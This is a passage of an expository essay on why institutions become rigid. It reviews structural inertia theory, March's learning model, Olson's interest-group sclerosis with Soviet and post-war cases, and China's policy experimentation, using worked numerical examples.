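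Selection can make a population of organizations more rigid even if no single organization becomes more rigid. Suppose an industry has 100 rigid firms that never reorganize and 100 flexible firms that often do. If 5% of the rigid firms and 10% of the flexible ones close each year, about 60 rigid firms and 35 flexible ones remain after ten years, and the rigid share has risen from 50% to 63%.

Under Hannan and Freeman's definition, an organization has high inertia if it reorganizes much more slowly than its environment changes. A firm that needs five years to reorganize is inert in an industry that changes every year, but not in one that changes once in a generation. If the firm tries to follow yearly changes, it will always finish too late, so it may do better to stay as it is.

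### Core and periphery

Some features matter more than others to what an organization is. Hannan and Freeman listed four core features, in this order:

- **Stated goals**, which an organization uses to win support. A newspaper's goal might be to give its city honest news.
- **Forms of authority**, such as whether the owner or the editor decides what to print.
- **Core technology**, including equipment and the skills of the staff.
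- **Marketing strategy**, in the broad sense of whom the organization serves and how it attracts resources.

Peripheral features protect the core from shocks or connect it to the outside world. A newspaper might set up a joint venture with another paper or share a director with a bank. Hannan and Freeman expected organizations to change such features more often than the core, and with little risk.

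They thought changing an organization's core was dangerous because it destroys the advantages of age. Staff have to learn new roles, old routines stop fitting together, and customers no longer know what to expect. The risk of failure rises back towards that of a new organization.

The process of changing can harm an organization even if the content of the change, meaning the new arrangement itself, is an improvement once it is in place. Suppose an old firm has a 2% yearly risk of failing and could cut this to 1% by replacing its technology. During the changeover, its risk is 10% in the first year, then 8%, 6%, 4% and 2%, before settling at 1%. It has a 73% chance of surviving those five years, compared with 90% if it had kept the old technology. It takes 26 years for the change to improve the firm's chance of still being in business. An organization that wants to last for centuries should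 make the change anyway, but managers who expect to leave in five years have little reason to.

The idea of a return to a newcomer's risk assumes that organizations become safer as they age. Singh and Lumsden (1990), in *Theory and Research in Organizational Ecology*, reviewed the evidence and found that most of it supports this "liability of newness". (Premodern states seem to show the opposite pattern in their first two centuries, so findings about firms may not carry over to regimes.)

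But the average risk could fall with age for another reason. If half of all new restaurants are badly run and close within two years, older restaurants will fail less often even though no restaurant has become safer. There would then be no reason to expect a well-run old restaurant to face a newcomer's risk again after changing its menu. Singh and Lumsden take this possibility seriously, though they report that Hannan still found that risk fell with age after allowing for hidden differences between organizations.

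### Cascades of change

Researchers disagree about which organizational changes count as core. Dobrev, Kim and Carroll note in *Shifting Gears, Shifting Niches* that Jitendra Singh and colleagues treated a new chief executive as a peripheral change, while Dobrev himself had treated a new editor-in-chief as a core one.

In *Cascading Organizational Change*, Hannan, Pólos and Carroll drop the fixed list, which they consider unfounded, and look instead at how many further changes a change sets off. When one unit changes its structure, the arrangements of the units under it may break the new rules. Those units then have to adjust, and their adjustments may cause trouble further down. After General Motors adopted a decentralized structure in 1920, it had to change its product policy, coordination and finances to match. Alfred Sloan, who drew up the plan, recalled that nobody could have deduced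 from it which decisions the divisions would keep.

Suppose that a head office changes its rules, that every unit under it has to adapt, and that each adjustment takes four months. The disruption depends on who directs whom:

- If the head office directs the sales department and the factory separately, they adjust at the same time. Between them they spend eight months adjusting, but the change is over in four.
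- If the head office directs sales and sales directs the factory, the total is still eight months. But the factory cannot start until sales has finished, so the change takes eight months.
- If the head office directs both and sales also directs the factory, the factory has to adjust twice, and the total rises to twelve months.

In practice, a change may leave some units undisturbed. Let *p* be the probability that a change in one unit disturbs a unit directly under it. The expected numbers of adjustments are then 2*p*, *p* + *p*² and 2*p* + *p*². If *p* is 0.5, these come to 1, 0.75 and 1.25 adjustments, or 4, 3 and 5 months of work. Hannan and colleagues use the expected number of adjustments to measure how central the head office is. They prove that the expected time an organization spends reorganizing is proportional to the centrality of the unit that began the change.

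*Structural Inertia and Organizational Change Revisited I* (Hannan, Polos and Carroll, 2002) assumes that units miss opportunities while they are reorganizing. In its model, these missed opportunities reduce the organization's resources and raise its risk of failure, and the risk rises the longer the reorganization lasts. These theorems are only as good as their assumptions, and the model cannot provide evidence that reorganizing makes units miss opportunities, because it assumes that they do.

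Managers could avoid much of the damage if they foresaw how long a cascade would last. In 1999 Xerox merged 36 billing centres into three while moving its 15,000 sales staff from regional to industry-specific units. Billing errors multiplied, sales staff spent much of their time sorting out problems, and customers left. Within 18 months the company had ousted its new chief executive.

Hannan, Pòlos and Carroll (2004) prove in *The evolution of inertia* that the median level of inertia rises over time in a closed population of organizations, and that selection favours inertia more strongly when organizations are intricate and when managers cannot see how the parts are connected. Rigidity is therefore partly a substitute for foresight, because it keeps firms from reorganizations whose effects their managers cannot predict. In the industry with 200 firms, suppose better foresight let the flexible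 firms avoid their worst reorganizations, so that 6% of them closed each year instead of 10%. After ten years, about 53% of the surviving firms would be rigid, instead of 63%.

### Do organizations that change fail more often?

Kelly and Amburgey tested the theory on 136 American airlines between 1962 and 1985, during which 62 failed. They defined a core change as a switch between carrying one product, such as passengers, and carrying several, or a move into or out of other businesses. None of these changes had a clear effect on survival.

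The study could easily have missed a real effect. It recorded only 89 core changes, and the standard error of each estimated effect was nearly as large as the estimate itself, or larger. It also covered only strategy, leaving out goals, authority and technology. It did not count some of the largest changes of the period, such as the move to hub-and-spoke routes.

Older airlines were less likely to make some of these changes, as Hannan and Freeman had predicted. But older organizations were more likely to change their core in two earlier studies from Toronto, one of 389 voluntary organizations (Singh, Tucker and Meinhard, 1988) and one of 756 day-care centres (Joel Baum, 1990). Long-lasting organizations are therefore not always hard to change, though Kelly and Amburgey point out that both studies covered fairly new kinds of organization, so even the oldest may not have been very old.

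Earlier tests of whether change is dangerous also had mixed results. Singh, House and Tucker (1986) found that voluntary organizations failed more often after changing their service area or sponsor, but not after changing their goals or structure. Another study by the same three researchers linked a new chief executive to fewer failures. In her early results on Californian savings and loan associations, Heather Haveman linked three kinds of core change to more failures, but found no link for five others. In the version published in 1992, *Between a Rock and a Hard Place*, she concluded that change can improve survival if it responds to an upheaval and builds on what an organization already does well.

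The study of American car makers by Dobrev and colleagues covers a much longer period, from 1885 to 1981, and includes 2,197 firms, many of them tiny. They located each firm in the market by the midpoint of its models' range of engine power, and counted any shift in that midpoint as a core change. They also controlled for the firm's position in the market, to separate the effect of the process of changing from the effect of what changed.

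For firms of all sizes taken together, a shift had no clear effect on survival. When the researchers let the effect vary with size, they found that a shift raised the risk of failure for firms that made between about 6 and 1,000,000 cars a year. The increase was greatest, at about 1.7 times, for firms that made 2,600. Shifts were associated with a lower risk among the very smallest and very largest firms. The researchers had expected large firms to suffer more because they are more complex, and the very largest to avoid this harm because they have resources to spare.

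Firms whose engines varied widely in horsepower coped better. A range of 67 horsepower was enough to cancel even the largest increase in risk, although the average range was only about 13. Firms that had shifted more often in the past were also more likely to survive, perhaps because they had learned how to change.

That experience also made firms more likely to change when they had less reason to. When the position of the industry's leaders was changing, a firm with 17 earlier shifts was about twice as likely to shift again as a firm with none. When the leaders' position was stable, and there was less reason to move, the more experienced firm was 4.3 times as likely to shift as the other. Kelly and Amburgey likewise found that airlines tended to repeat the kinds of change they had made before, so an organization can keep changing without adapting to its circumstances.

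An organization may change because it is already failing, which would make change look more dangerous than it is. Even without that problem, the results support only a weaker version of the theory, that some core changes are dangerous for some organizations.

### Conformity and learning

An organization with reliable routines may still be wrong about the world. *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) distinguishes exploration, the search for new possibilities, from exploitation, the use and refinement of what an organization already knows. Exploitation brings results sooner and more predictably, so organizations that learn from experience tend to neglect exploration.

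He built a simple model of how this happens. Reality consists of 30 facts, each with the value 1 or −1. Fifty people hold beliefs about these facts, and so does the organization, in an official "code" that starts with no opinions. Two things happen in each period:

- Each person who disagrees with the code about a fact adopts the code's view with probability *p*₁. (If the code has no opinion, nothing happens.)
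- The code moves towards the majority view among the people who are right about more facts than it is. If those who disagree with the code outnumber those who agree by *k*, it changes with probability 1 − (1 − *p*₂)ᵏ. For example, if *p*₂ is 0.5 and *k* is 3, the probability is 87.5%.

Eventually everyone believes the same things, some of them false, and learning stops. March found that an organization ends up knowing more if its members adopt its code of shared beliefs slowly. Only members who disagree with the code can improve it, and slow learners disagree for longer. A mix of fast and slow learners also does better than a uniform group with the same average learning speed. The slow learners contribute most of the new knowledge, but the fast learners benefit most from it until beliefs converge, so nobody has an obvious personal reason to learn slowly.

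Staff turnover can also preserve disagreement. New recruits know less on average than the people they replace, but they are sometimes right where the organization's code is wrong. Moderate turnover improves the code when members adopt it quickly, but turnover makes it worse when they adopt it slowly, because the organization then makes too little use of what it knows. *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, which adds more realistic features to the simulation, also finds that a little turnover helps and reduces the harm from rapid indoctrination.

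Turnover matters more when the world changes. Suppose everyone starts out right about all 30 facts and then stops learning, and each fact has a 2% chance of reversing in each period. They will be right about 72% of the facts after 20 periods and 56% after 50, when guessing would give 50%. In March's simulation with this rate of change, an organization without turnover eventually did no better than chance. With 10% turnover per period, its code stayed moderately accurate.

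This supports the sceptics' claim that suppressing variation lowers adaptive capacity, but the complete decay depends on the strong assumption that people never observe reality and so learn only by copying. Real farmers notice when a crop fails, whatever the official doctrine. A real organization should lose touch with reality more slowly than in the model, unless it punishes people who report what they see.

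An organization doesn't always need to be the best, either. March shows that among many competitors, reliable performers seldom come last or first. Suppose an organization always performs at the same level, one that beats any single rival 70% of the time. Against ten independent rivals, it comes first only 2.8% of the time, compared with 9% for an organization just like the others, but it comes last less than once in 100,000 contests. Reliable routines are therefore a good strategy when only the worst performer is eliminated, but a poor one when only the best survives.

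Some companies try to get the benefits of both by giving exploration to a separate unit. In *The Ambidextrous Organization* (2004), Charles O'Reilly and Michael Tushman examined 35 attempts at breakthrough innovation. About nine in ten succeeded when a separate unit ran the project and senior managers tied it to the rest of the company, compared with a quarter of those run within existing departments. The sample was small, and O'Reilly and Tushman already advocated separate units.

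The cascade model suggests why separation might work. When the factory answers to both sales and the head office, lowering *p* from 0.5 to 0.1 cuts the expected number of further adjustments from 1.25 to 0.21. But the rest of the organization benefits only when it adopts the new methods, and adopting them may set off the cascade that separation avoided.

### Keeping the mission and changing the rest

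Structural inertia theory partly supports the idea that an institution can keep its goals while changing in other ways. Stated goals come first among Hannan and Freeman's core features, so selection should tend to preserve them. In the cascade model, a unit with no subordinate units can change without disturbing any other unit.

However, Hannan and Freeman's core includes methods as well as goals: authority, technology and strategy all belong to it. A theocracy that kept its faith but replaced its courts, army and economy would therefore be changing most of its core, with the dangers that brings. It could avoid those dangers by changing only its periphery, but then it might be unable to meet a threat that called for a different economy.

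None of these tests compared organizations that changed everything except their goals with organizations that changed their goals as well. The voluntary organizations in Toronto did not fail more often after changing their goals, so goals may not be the most dangerous feature to change. Some organizations survive by changing their goals. The charity now called the March of Dimes, which Franklin Roosevelt founded in 1938 to fight polio, turned to birth defects after vaccines had brought polio under control in the United States. A regime that achieves its goal, or whose goal becomes obsolete, may also drift toward a new one.

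Conformity about goals might also do less harm than conformity about facts. The people in March's model disagree only about what is true, so a regime could in principle insist on its goals while letting officials argue about everything else. But March warns that turnover helps much less if recruits already think like the organization. A party that admits only loyal members will have this problem if loyal people also tend to share its views on how the economy works or what its enemies will do. To avoid it, the party would need a loyalty test that people with unorthodox views on those questions could pass.

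## Do interest groups slow down societies that stay stable for long?

The American economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982) that the longer a society stays stable, the more distributional coalitions it gathers. These are organized groups that seek a larger share of income for their members at the expense of total output. He argued that they make the economy slower to change and reduce its growth, a condition he called institutional sclerosis.

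He first applied the theory mainly to democracies, where people are free to organize. He later extended it to the Soviet Union, where the rulers had banned independent organizations but, in his view, still lost control to coalitions of their own officials.

### Why narrow groups organize first

Suppose a country has a million households, and 1,000 of them grow sugar and want a ban on imported sugar. The ban would cost every household $100 a year, or $100 million in total, and raise the growers' income by $20 million, or $20,000 each. The other $80 million would be wasted, because the country would be growing sugar it could buy more cheaply abroad.

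Suppose $2 million is enough to pay for either a campaign for the ban or one that stops it. The households could stop it for $2 each and save $100. But no one household's $2 affects the outcome, and a household that keeps its money still gets cheap sugar if the others pay. Olson had analysed this free-rider problem in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). If most households reason this way, nobody will pay for the campaign.

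Growers are tempted to free-ride too, but each has far more at stake, and a small group can easily see who hasn't paid. *Explaining the rain*, Heckelman's review of the theory after 25 years, describes other ways to overcome free-riding. A group can offer benefits to members only, such as cheap insurance, or ostracize people who stay out. One member may also gain enough to pay for everything. An estate that grew a quarter of the sugar would gain $5 million from the ban, so it would be willing to fund the whole campaign even if the other growers paid nothing.

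Groups rarely lobby this way for faster economic growth, because a group that did would bear all the costs of the campaign and receive only a small share of the benefits.

Larger groups have different incentives. The growers bear only 0.1% of the cost of the ban. If they belonged to a federation of half the country's households, its members would together gain $20 million and pay $50 million, so the federation should oppose the ban. In general, a group that bears a share *s* of a policy's cost gains as long as the total cost is less than 1/*s* times the benefit to its members. That limit is 100 times the benefit for a group that bears 1% of the cost, and twice the benefit for a group that bears half.

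Olson called such broad groups "encompassing" and thought they could help an economy grow, but they are the hardest to organize. According to Rosser, in *The rise and decline of Mancur Olson's view*, Olson thought they had a better chance in a small and homogeneous society such as Sweden.

### How coalitions accumulate

Even a small interest group needs time to find leaders and agree on who pays. Once it offers its members a useful benefit, such as cheap insurance, it seldom dissolves, because people who joined for the benefit keep paying their dues whether or not the lobbying succeeds.

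If two interest groups form each year and 1% of existing ones dissolve, a country that starts with none will have about 19 after ten years, 79 after fifty and 127 after a hundred. The number never passes 200, because at that level two groups would dissolve each year, as many as form. Interest groups can therefore accumulate for centuries without bringing an economy to a halt.

Marginal Revolution's *The Rise and Decline and Rise Again of Mancur Olson* lists several effects Olson expected. Coalitions decide slowly because their members have to bargain with one another and with other groups. They tend to fix prices instead of quantities because members can easily see what a rival charges but not how much it sells. Regulation also becomes more complex as groups multiply.

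Coalitions resist new technology when it threatens their members' income. Law & Liberty's *Interest Groups and the Rise, or Decline, of the American Nation* gives the example of American car dealers, who have lobbied state legislatures, with some success, to stop Tesla from selling its electric cars directly to customers.

If Olson is right, interest groups can make a society less able to adapt just by protecting their own incomes, even if no ruler tries to suppress new ideas. His theory is therefore a stronger challenge to permanent regimes than the argument that censorship stifles novelty, because a regime that tolerated every kind of experiment would still accumulate interest groups.

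War, revolution or foreign occupation can destroy the coalitions and let growth speed up again. But Olson didn't recommend constant upheaval, because it gives people new opportunities to seize wealth. As Heckelman explains, the theory predicts the fastest growth in countries that have recently been through an upheaval and now expect to be stable.

### Germany, Japan and Britain

Olson's main example was the period after the Second World War. He argued that the German and Japanese economies grew quickly because defeat had broken the power of their interest groups, while Britain kept its old groups and fell behind. Woodruff (2001), in a hostile review of Olson's last book, calls this account "flatly absurd" given the interest groups in Germany and Japan and what the occupiers did there, but gives no details.

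A rival explanation is catch-up, in which a poor country grows quickly by borrowing technology that richer countries have already developed. Lane and Ersson (1986), in *Political Institutions, Public Policy and Economic Growth*, compared this with the interest-group explanation in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. Between 1961 and 1970, Japan's economy grew by an average of 10.7% a year and Britain's by 2.8%, but Japan had also started out much poorer. So had Greece, Portugal, Spain and Turkey, which grew quickly even though they had not lost the Second World War.

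Countries' incomes in 1957 explained less than half of the differences in their growth. The fit improved when Lane and Ersson added an index of how long each country's institutions had lasted without a major break, and the index mattered more than starting income. This supports Olson, although the index partly measured how early a country had modernized, which could affect growth for other reasons. Union membership, a more direct measure of organized interests, explained little more of the differences.

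West Germany fits the theory less well than Japan. From 1961 to 1983 it grew by less than 3.3% a year, which put it in the same slow group as Britain.

Economic growth in Japan and Germany slowed further in later decades. Olson's theory predicts this, since new coalitions should have formed during the long peace. The catch-up explanation predicts it too, because a country that has reached the technological frontier has less technology left to adopt from abroad. The slowdown therefore doesn't show which explanation is right.

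Britain's recovery is harder for Olson to explain. After 1979, Margaret Thatcher's government reduced the power of the trade unions, and over the next thirty years Britain grew faster than Germany or Japan. Rosser argues that this weakened Olson's central example, because a stable democracy had broken the power of its interest groups without an invasion or a revolution. In *The varieties of Eurosclerosis*, Olson (1996) still maintained that his theory explained the most dramatic differences in economic performance.

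Kenworthy (2009), in *Are Interest Groups the Source of Our Economic Woes?*, compared growth in 20 rich countries after 1973, adjusting for catch-up. He even counted the reforms of Thatcher, Ronald Reagan and New Zealand's government as upheavals when measuring how long each country had been stable. He found no link between growth and either the time since a country's last upheaval or its union membership.

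### American states and later tests

Olson also compared the states of the United States, which share a currency and a federal government. He counted each state's age from its admission to the Union, or from the end of the Civil War if it had joined the Confederacy. Older states had more labor union members and grew more slowly, and states with more union members also grew more slowly.

Olson's data came from the 1960s. Oates and Wallis used a panel covering the twentieth century in *Does Economic Sclerosis Set in With Age?* and found no convincing evidence that older states grew more slowly, other things being equal. Younger states also tended to have relatively large governments, although Olson's theory would suggest small ones.

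Only one version of Oates and Wallis's analysis supported Olson, and it assumed that people moved between states only because of interest groups. Suppose a young western state grows by 5% a year, and 3 points of this come from new arrivals. Olson's theory can account for those 3 points if the newcomers were all escaping the effects of interest groups in older states, but not if they came for the sunshine. Oates and Wallis consider it very difficult to separate these two kinds of migration.

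Political scientists had a similar dispute. Virginia Gray and David Lowery measured interest groups in the states more thoroughly and found effects quite different from those Olson expected. Paul Brace and Youssef Cohen object in *How much do interest groups influence state economic growth?* that Gray and Lowery misidentified the causes of growth in their model.

Heckelman's review is more favourable. He concludes that the theory has done well on the whole, with about equal support from statistical tests and from case studies of individual nations. But he notes that only a few studies directly tested whether stable societies accumulate more groups. Most looked for a link between stability and growth and assumed that coalitions were the cause.

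The assumption that interest groups multiply the longer a society stays stable is doubtful. Bischoff (2003), in *Determinants of the Increase in the Number of Interest Groups*, tested it on 21 OECD countries and found no significant effect. He suggests that groups may multiply because economies develop. If so, wealth could explain both why a long-stable society has many groups and why it grows slowly, since a rich society may have little catching up left to do.

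Hager (2020), in *Special Interest Groups and Growth*, analysed the conflicting results together and suggested that the theory is too broad and complex for such statistical tests to settle. The theory is therefore hard to refute, but nobody can use it to calculate how quickly a particular country will stagnate.

Heckelman and Wilson (2014), in *Interest Groups and the “Rise and Decline” of Growth*, found that countries with more interest groups had steadier growth. If the groups cause this steadiness, a regime that cared more about lasting than about getting rich might accept slower growth in exchange for fewer economic shocks.

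### How officials collude against a dictator

A dictator seems well placed to avoid sclerosis, since he can ban unions and arrest lobbyists. Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, argues that a secure autocrat also has a reason to avoid it, because he has an encompassing interest in his country. If he takes 60% of national income in taxes, he bears 60% of any loss that a lobby imposes, so he should reject nearly all the favours that narrow groups want.

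Olson thought Joseph Stalin used this position ruthlessly. Industry belonged to the state, which could invest the receipts as Stalin wished. The state took most of what workers produced, and they spent most of their basic pay on expensive necessities. But they kept more of what they earned by producing extra, so they still had a reason to work hard.

But the planners in Moscow needed to know how much each factory could make, and its manager had a strong incentive to understate it. If a factory could produce 120 tractors a month and its manager reported only 100, he would get an easy target and a safe bonus.

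Woodruff writes that, in Olson's account, two outside sources of information helped the planners catch a dishonest factory manager. Suppliers and customers could complain about spare capacity or shoddy goods, and rival factories could promise more output to win resources. If one manager offered 100 tractors and another offered 110 for the same steel, the planners would know that 100 was too low.

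Over time, managers learned to protect one another. Suppose there are ten tractor factories, and each manager has a 20% chance of revealing what such factories can really do. The planners have an 89% chance of hearing the truth from at least one of them. If the managers come to trust one another and each has only a 2% chance of revealing it, the planners' chance falls to 18%.

Murrell and Olson argue in *The Devolution of Centrally Planned Economies* (1991) that this collusion made planned economies even more rigid than market economies. One likely reason is that a cartel in a market economy may lose customers to a new firm or to imports, but in a planned economy no new firm could open without the state's permission.

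The collusion also affected what the regime pursued. Olson argued that once planners lacked reliable information, resources went to the enterprises and ministries with the most political influence instead of to the centre's priorities. The Soviet state could therefore keep its official goals while its economy increasingly served the aims of its managers.

Murrell and Olson estimated how much room each economy had for catch-up growth and compared this with how fast it grew. The planned economies did relatively well soon after the war, but their performance then worsened relative to market economies. One would expect this pattern if managers needed decades to learn to collude, but the evidence is indirect because growth rates don't measure how much managers were hiding.

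Woodruff denies that collusion increased. Ministries were already blocking the planners' priorities under Stalin, and enterprises traded with one another outside the plan as much in the 1930s as in the 1980s. Even under Leonid Brezhnev, pressure from the top could still produce impressive, if limited, shifts of resources. If collusion was always widespread, it could explain why the economy was inefficient but not why it got worse.

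Olson also thought a dictator could break up such networks by attacking his own officials, and he gave Mao's Cultural Revolution as an example. Woodruff replies that inflation and overinvestment, two supposed symptoms of sclerosis, were worse in China afterwards than in Brezhnev's Soviet Union.

### Other explanations of the Soviet decline

The Soviet economy may have slowed because it ran out of productive ways to use new machines. Ten tractor drivers who already have ten tractors gain little from five more. Easterly and Fischer (1995) argue in *The Soviet Economic Decline* that the Soviet economy was unusually bad at replacing workers with machines, so each new round of investment achieved less. They found that Soviet growth from 1960 to 1989 was the worst in the world after allowing for investment and education, and that military spending contributed modestly to the slowdown.

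They estimated that productivity growth that did not come from extra labour or capital stayed constant. That counts against Murrell and Olson, since worsening collusion should have slowed this growth. But managers who hoarded workers could also have made it harder to replace workers with machines, so the two explanations may overlap. Beare, in *The Soviet Economic Decline Revisited*, later found an error in the study that substantially changes its results, so the study cannot settle the question.

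In *Coercion, Compliance, and the Collapse of the Soviet Command Economy*, Harrison (2002) points out that theories of lobbying and corruption usually explain poor performance, not a sudden collapse like the Soviet one. He reports that Soviet output per head rose fivefold between 1928 and 1987. Growth slowed in the mid-1970s but never fell to zero. Then, from 1990, real incomes dropped by a third in four years.

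He attributes the collapse to the rising cost of coercion. In his model, a dictator pays to monitor workers, rewards them if they work hard and punishes them if they don't. For workers, the reward plus the punishment they avoid must outweigh the effort. The dictator must gain more from the extra output and the theft he prevents than he spends on monitoring and rewards.

Suppose hard work adds 10 units of output but takes effort that the workers value at 8. Monitoring uses 4 units and prevents the theft of 3, and a worker who shirks loses 3 as punishment. The workers need a reward of more than 5 to work hard, and the dictator benefits if he gives them less than 9, so the system works if they trust his promises. If monitoring later uses 7 units and the punishment shrinks to 1, the workers need more than 7, but the dictator benefits only if he gives them less than 6. He stops monitoring, the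 workers stop making the effort, and output, which had shown no sign of trouble, drops by all 10 units at once.

Harrison gives several reasons why these costs rose. Goods became more varied and harder to count. Sending a skilled engineer to a labour camp wasted more talent than sending an untrained labourer. In the late 1940s, some officials were already refusing to enforce Stalin's harsh penalties for absence from work. Party members did much of the monitoring, and their share of the adult population grew from under 1% in the early 1920s to 9% in the late 1980s. Harrison argues that a wave of strikes in 1989 set off the collapse.

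In this model a command economy can last as long as the regime can afford coercion, so its fall was not inevitable. Woodruff blames Mikhail Gorbachev, who dismantled the institutions that had run the planned economy for fifty years, and compares this to "a gunshot to the head". He adds that Olson's theory does not easily explain why communism collapsed almost simultaneously across Europe, since there is no obvious reason why managers in so many countries would have perfected their collusion at the same time.

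The end of communism did not bring growth like that of post-war Germany and Japan. In *Why the Transition from Communism Is So Difficult*, Olson (1995) attributes the difference to who held power afterwards. After the defeat of fascism, majorities with a broad stake in the economy prevailed. The fall of communism left the large state enterprises in place, and the managers who had colluded against the planners then lobbied the new governments.

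## How has the Chinese Communist Party changed its policies and kept its power?

The Chinese Communist Party modelled its planned economy on that of the Soviet Union, where the system may have become rigid as officials learned to collude. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991, but the party still rules China 35 years later. Since 1978 it has handed collective farmland to families, opened stock exchanges and let private firms become the main employers in the cities, but it has never let a rival party compete for power. China is therefore the leading example of a regime that changes its methods without giving up its claim to rule.

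### Experimentation under hierarchy

In *Policy Experimentation in China's Economic Rise*, the political scientist Sebastian Heilmann (2008) traces much of this flexibility to a habit of trying policies in a few places before adopting them everywhere. He calls the pattern "experimentation under hierarchy" because local officials test policies but the central government decides what to do with the results. China often put policies into practice before writing them into law, whereas governments elsewhere usually study a problem and pass a law before acting.

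The central government has three main tools for this:

- **Trial regulations** are provisional rules that a ministry can easily revise or withdraw.
- **Pilot projects**, which the Chinese call "experimental points", test one policy in selected places or enterprises.
- **Special zones** give a local government wide discretion to test many policies together, as Shenzhen has done since 1980.

A typical pilot begins when a ministry publishes guidelines. Provinces choose cities or counties to take part, and each writes its own plan. If the ministry likes the results, it adds places in further waves, holds up some early sites as models and finally issues a national policy. If it doesn't, it usually lets the pilot stop growing without openly cancelling it.

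Some experiments start without permission. Heilmann (2009), in *Maximum Tinkering under Uncertainty*, explains that local officials can justify these as a search for ways to meet priorities their superiors have announced. Senior leaders then protect or stop each experiment, depending on how useful it looks. He calls this combination of long-term priorities and local trials "foresighted tinkering".

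The Communists were testing policies in a few places before the market reforms. In the 1940s they didn't have enough administrators to redistribute land everywhere at once, so they began in a few areas and adjusted the policy as they extended it to others. Deng Xiaoping and Chen Yun, two of the party's most senior leaders, made such trials a standard part of economic reform in the 1980s and 1990s.

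### How China got a bankruptcy law

Bankruptcy law shows how slow this process can be. In the early 1980s, a Chinese state factory could lose money indefinitely because the state would not let it fail. Work on national bankruptcy rules began in 1983, as state enterprises' debts grew, according to The Tokyo Foundation's *Made in China 2025 and the Role of Policy Experimentation* (2023).

The north-eastern city of Shenyang issued its own trial bankruptcy rules in 1985. In August 1986 it declared a small maker of explosion-proof equipment bankrupt, the first such case in Communist China. That December the National People's Congress adopted the national *Law of the People's Republic of China on Enterprise Bankruptcy* (1986), but only "for trial implementation". The law covered only state enterprises and did not take effect until 1988.

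Chinese courts seldom used the bankruptcy law at first. State enterprises provided housing, health care and pensions as well as wages, so closing one could leave its workers with nothing. In 1994 the government began a pilot in 18 cities that let a failed factory sell its land and use the money to resettle its workers before it paid its creditors. The pilot later spread to more than 100 cities.

The government started drafting a permanent law when it launched this pilot. The ABI, an American association of bankruptcy specialists, reports that the drafting took 12 years and that some local governments interfered heavily in court cases in the meantime. The legislature adopted the law in August 2006, and it took effect in June 2007, 24 years after the work began.

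Heilmann (2008), in *Experimentation under Hierarchy*, concedes that the long series of trials in state industry left resources in the wrong places and looks wasteful by narrow economic standards. But he argues that the trials taught officials what might work and wore down opposition. The big reforms came only after outside shocks, such as the Asian financial crisis of 1997, and by then the government had years of local experience to draw on.

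The party also had time to reform the state sector gradually, because fast growth in private and foreign firms reduced the pressure to fix it at once. A regime with a shrinking economy might not have been able to spend two decades making small changes.

### Why officials took part

The political scientist Yuen Yuen Ang calls a similar process "directed improvisation" in *How China Escaped the Poverty Trap* (2016). In her account, central leaders set the direction and the limits, and local officials improvised within them. The process resembled evolution, in that local governments produced many variants of a policy and the leaders selected among them using clear measures of success, above all economic growth. Regions also found different niches and learned from one another.

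Andrew Nathan gave a broader explanation of the party's survival in *Authoritarian Resilience* (2003), arguing that the party had become stronger by making its own workings more regular. In his account, leaders handed over power by accepted norms, officials rose more by merit than by faction, government bodies specialized, and citizens had some ways to complain without challenging the regime. The norms for handing over power have since weakened. China abolished the two-term limit on its presidency in 2018, and Xi Jinping, who has led the party since 2012, is now in his third term.

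Nathan's and Ang's accounts both depend on officials expecting to be promoted for good results. That expectation gives officials a reason to try something new, but also to make their experiments look more successful than they are.

### What the central government learns from pilots

Wang and Yang (2021), in *Policy Experimentation in China*, collected 19,812 government documents from 1980 to 2020 and identified 633 policy experiments that 98 central ministries and commissions had initiated. The average experiment lasted a little over two years, and about 54% became national policy.

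Some policy experiments spread from a few places to the whole country. Trading in carbon emission permits began in five cities and two provinces in 2011 and became national policy in 2021. A scheme to make it easier to start a company went national in only three years. But insurance against agricultural catastrophes never spread beyond its 14 trial provinces. Because 46% of experiments failed to become national policy, many were probably real tests and not just formalities for decisions the government had already made.

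However, the policy experiments were not fair tests. In 80.7% of them, the trial sites were richer on average than comparable places that did not take part. If ministries had chosen sites at random, this would have happened in only about half. The state planning commission's own guidance says that sites should be fairly representative.

Wang and Yang trace nearly half of this bias to officials' careers and connections. Local leaders who took part in a successful experiment had a 22.3% higher chance of promotion, while those in a failed one saw no such benefit. Leaders with better career prospects joined more experiments. When a new minister had once worked in a province, the ministry assigned it 28.8% more experiments. The central government also tended to avoid places with recent unrest, although a policy that works only in calm places may cause trouble elsewhere.

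Local governments also put more effort into a policy during its trial, spending about 5% more on the policy area being tested. They did not increase spending in this way when the policy went national.

Suppose a policy adds 2 points to growth in a rich county and subtracts 1 point in a poor one, and 40% of counties are rich. Across the country, it adds an average of 0.2 points. A trial in eight rich counties and two poor ones would show an average gain of 1.4 points. If extra spending during the trial adds another 0.5, the ministry sees a gain of 1.9 points, more than nine times what the policy will achieve nationally.

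The central government does not fully correct for these problems. Wang and Yang looked at counties that received more money from land sales during a trial for reasons unrelated to the policy. If a county's land revenue doubled in a given year, the policy being tried there was 2.9 percentage points more likely to go national. When policies spread beyond the trial sites, their effects on local growth shrank by 74% on average.

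Soviet factory managers understated what they could produce, whereas Chinese local leaders have a reason to exaggerate what a policy can achieve. Either way, national leaders get distorted information. The Chinese distortion is probably less damaging because leaders can still see a wide range of policies in action, but it makes them too optimistic and steers them towards policies that suit rich regions.

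One reform shows how a broader trial can help the government judge a policy. From the early 2000s the government let many counties deal directly with their province on budgets, bypassing the city above them. The trial began in richer counties, which benefited, and later moved to poorer ones, which did worse. Wang and Yang estimate that a national version would have had no net effect on growth. The government ended the trial in 2015, after it had covered 1,246 counties, without extending it to the rest. If the government had decided early, based on the rich counties alone, it could easily have extended the reform nationwide.

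Their data leave out local experiments that never won central approval, so the true failure rate must be higher than 46%. They also don't compare China's experiments with what would have happened without any. A biased pilot may still be much better than imposing an untested policy on the whole country, as Mao Zedong did with the Great Leap Forward in 1958.

### Growth and social goods

Heilmann found that policy experiments worked best where political elites could profit from them. A mayor who attracted a foreign factory gained tax revenue, a better chance of promotion, and perhaps some business for relatives. Experiments largely failed to provide social goods such as health care. He thought these needed both strict enforcement by the central government and active supervision by the public, but the party was reluctant to allow public supervision.

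There are exceptions. Heilmann accepts Wang Shaoguang's evidence that local initiatives shaped national policy on rural health care for decades. More recently, Yang and Yang found that some pilots in county health reform expanded successfully, while others stalled or were suspended by the authorities.

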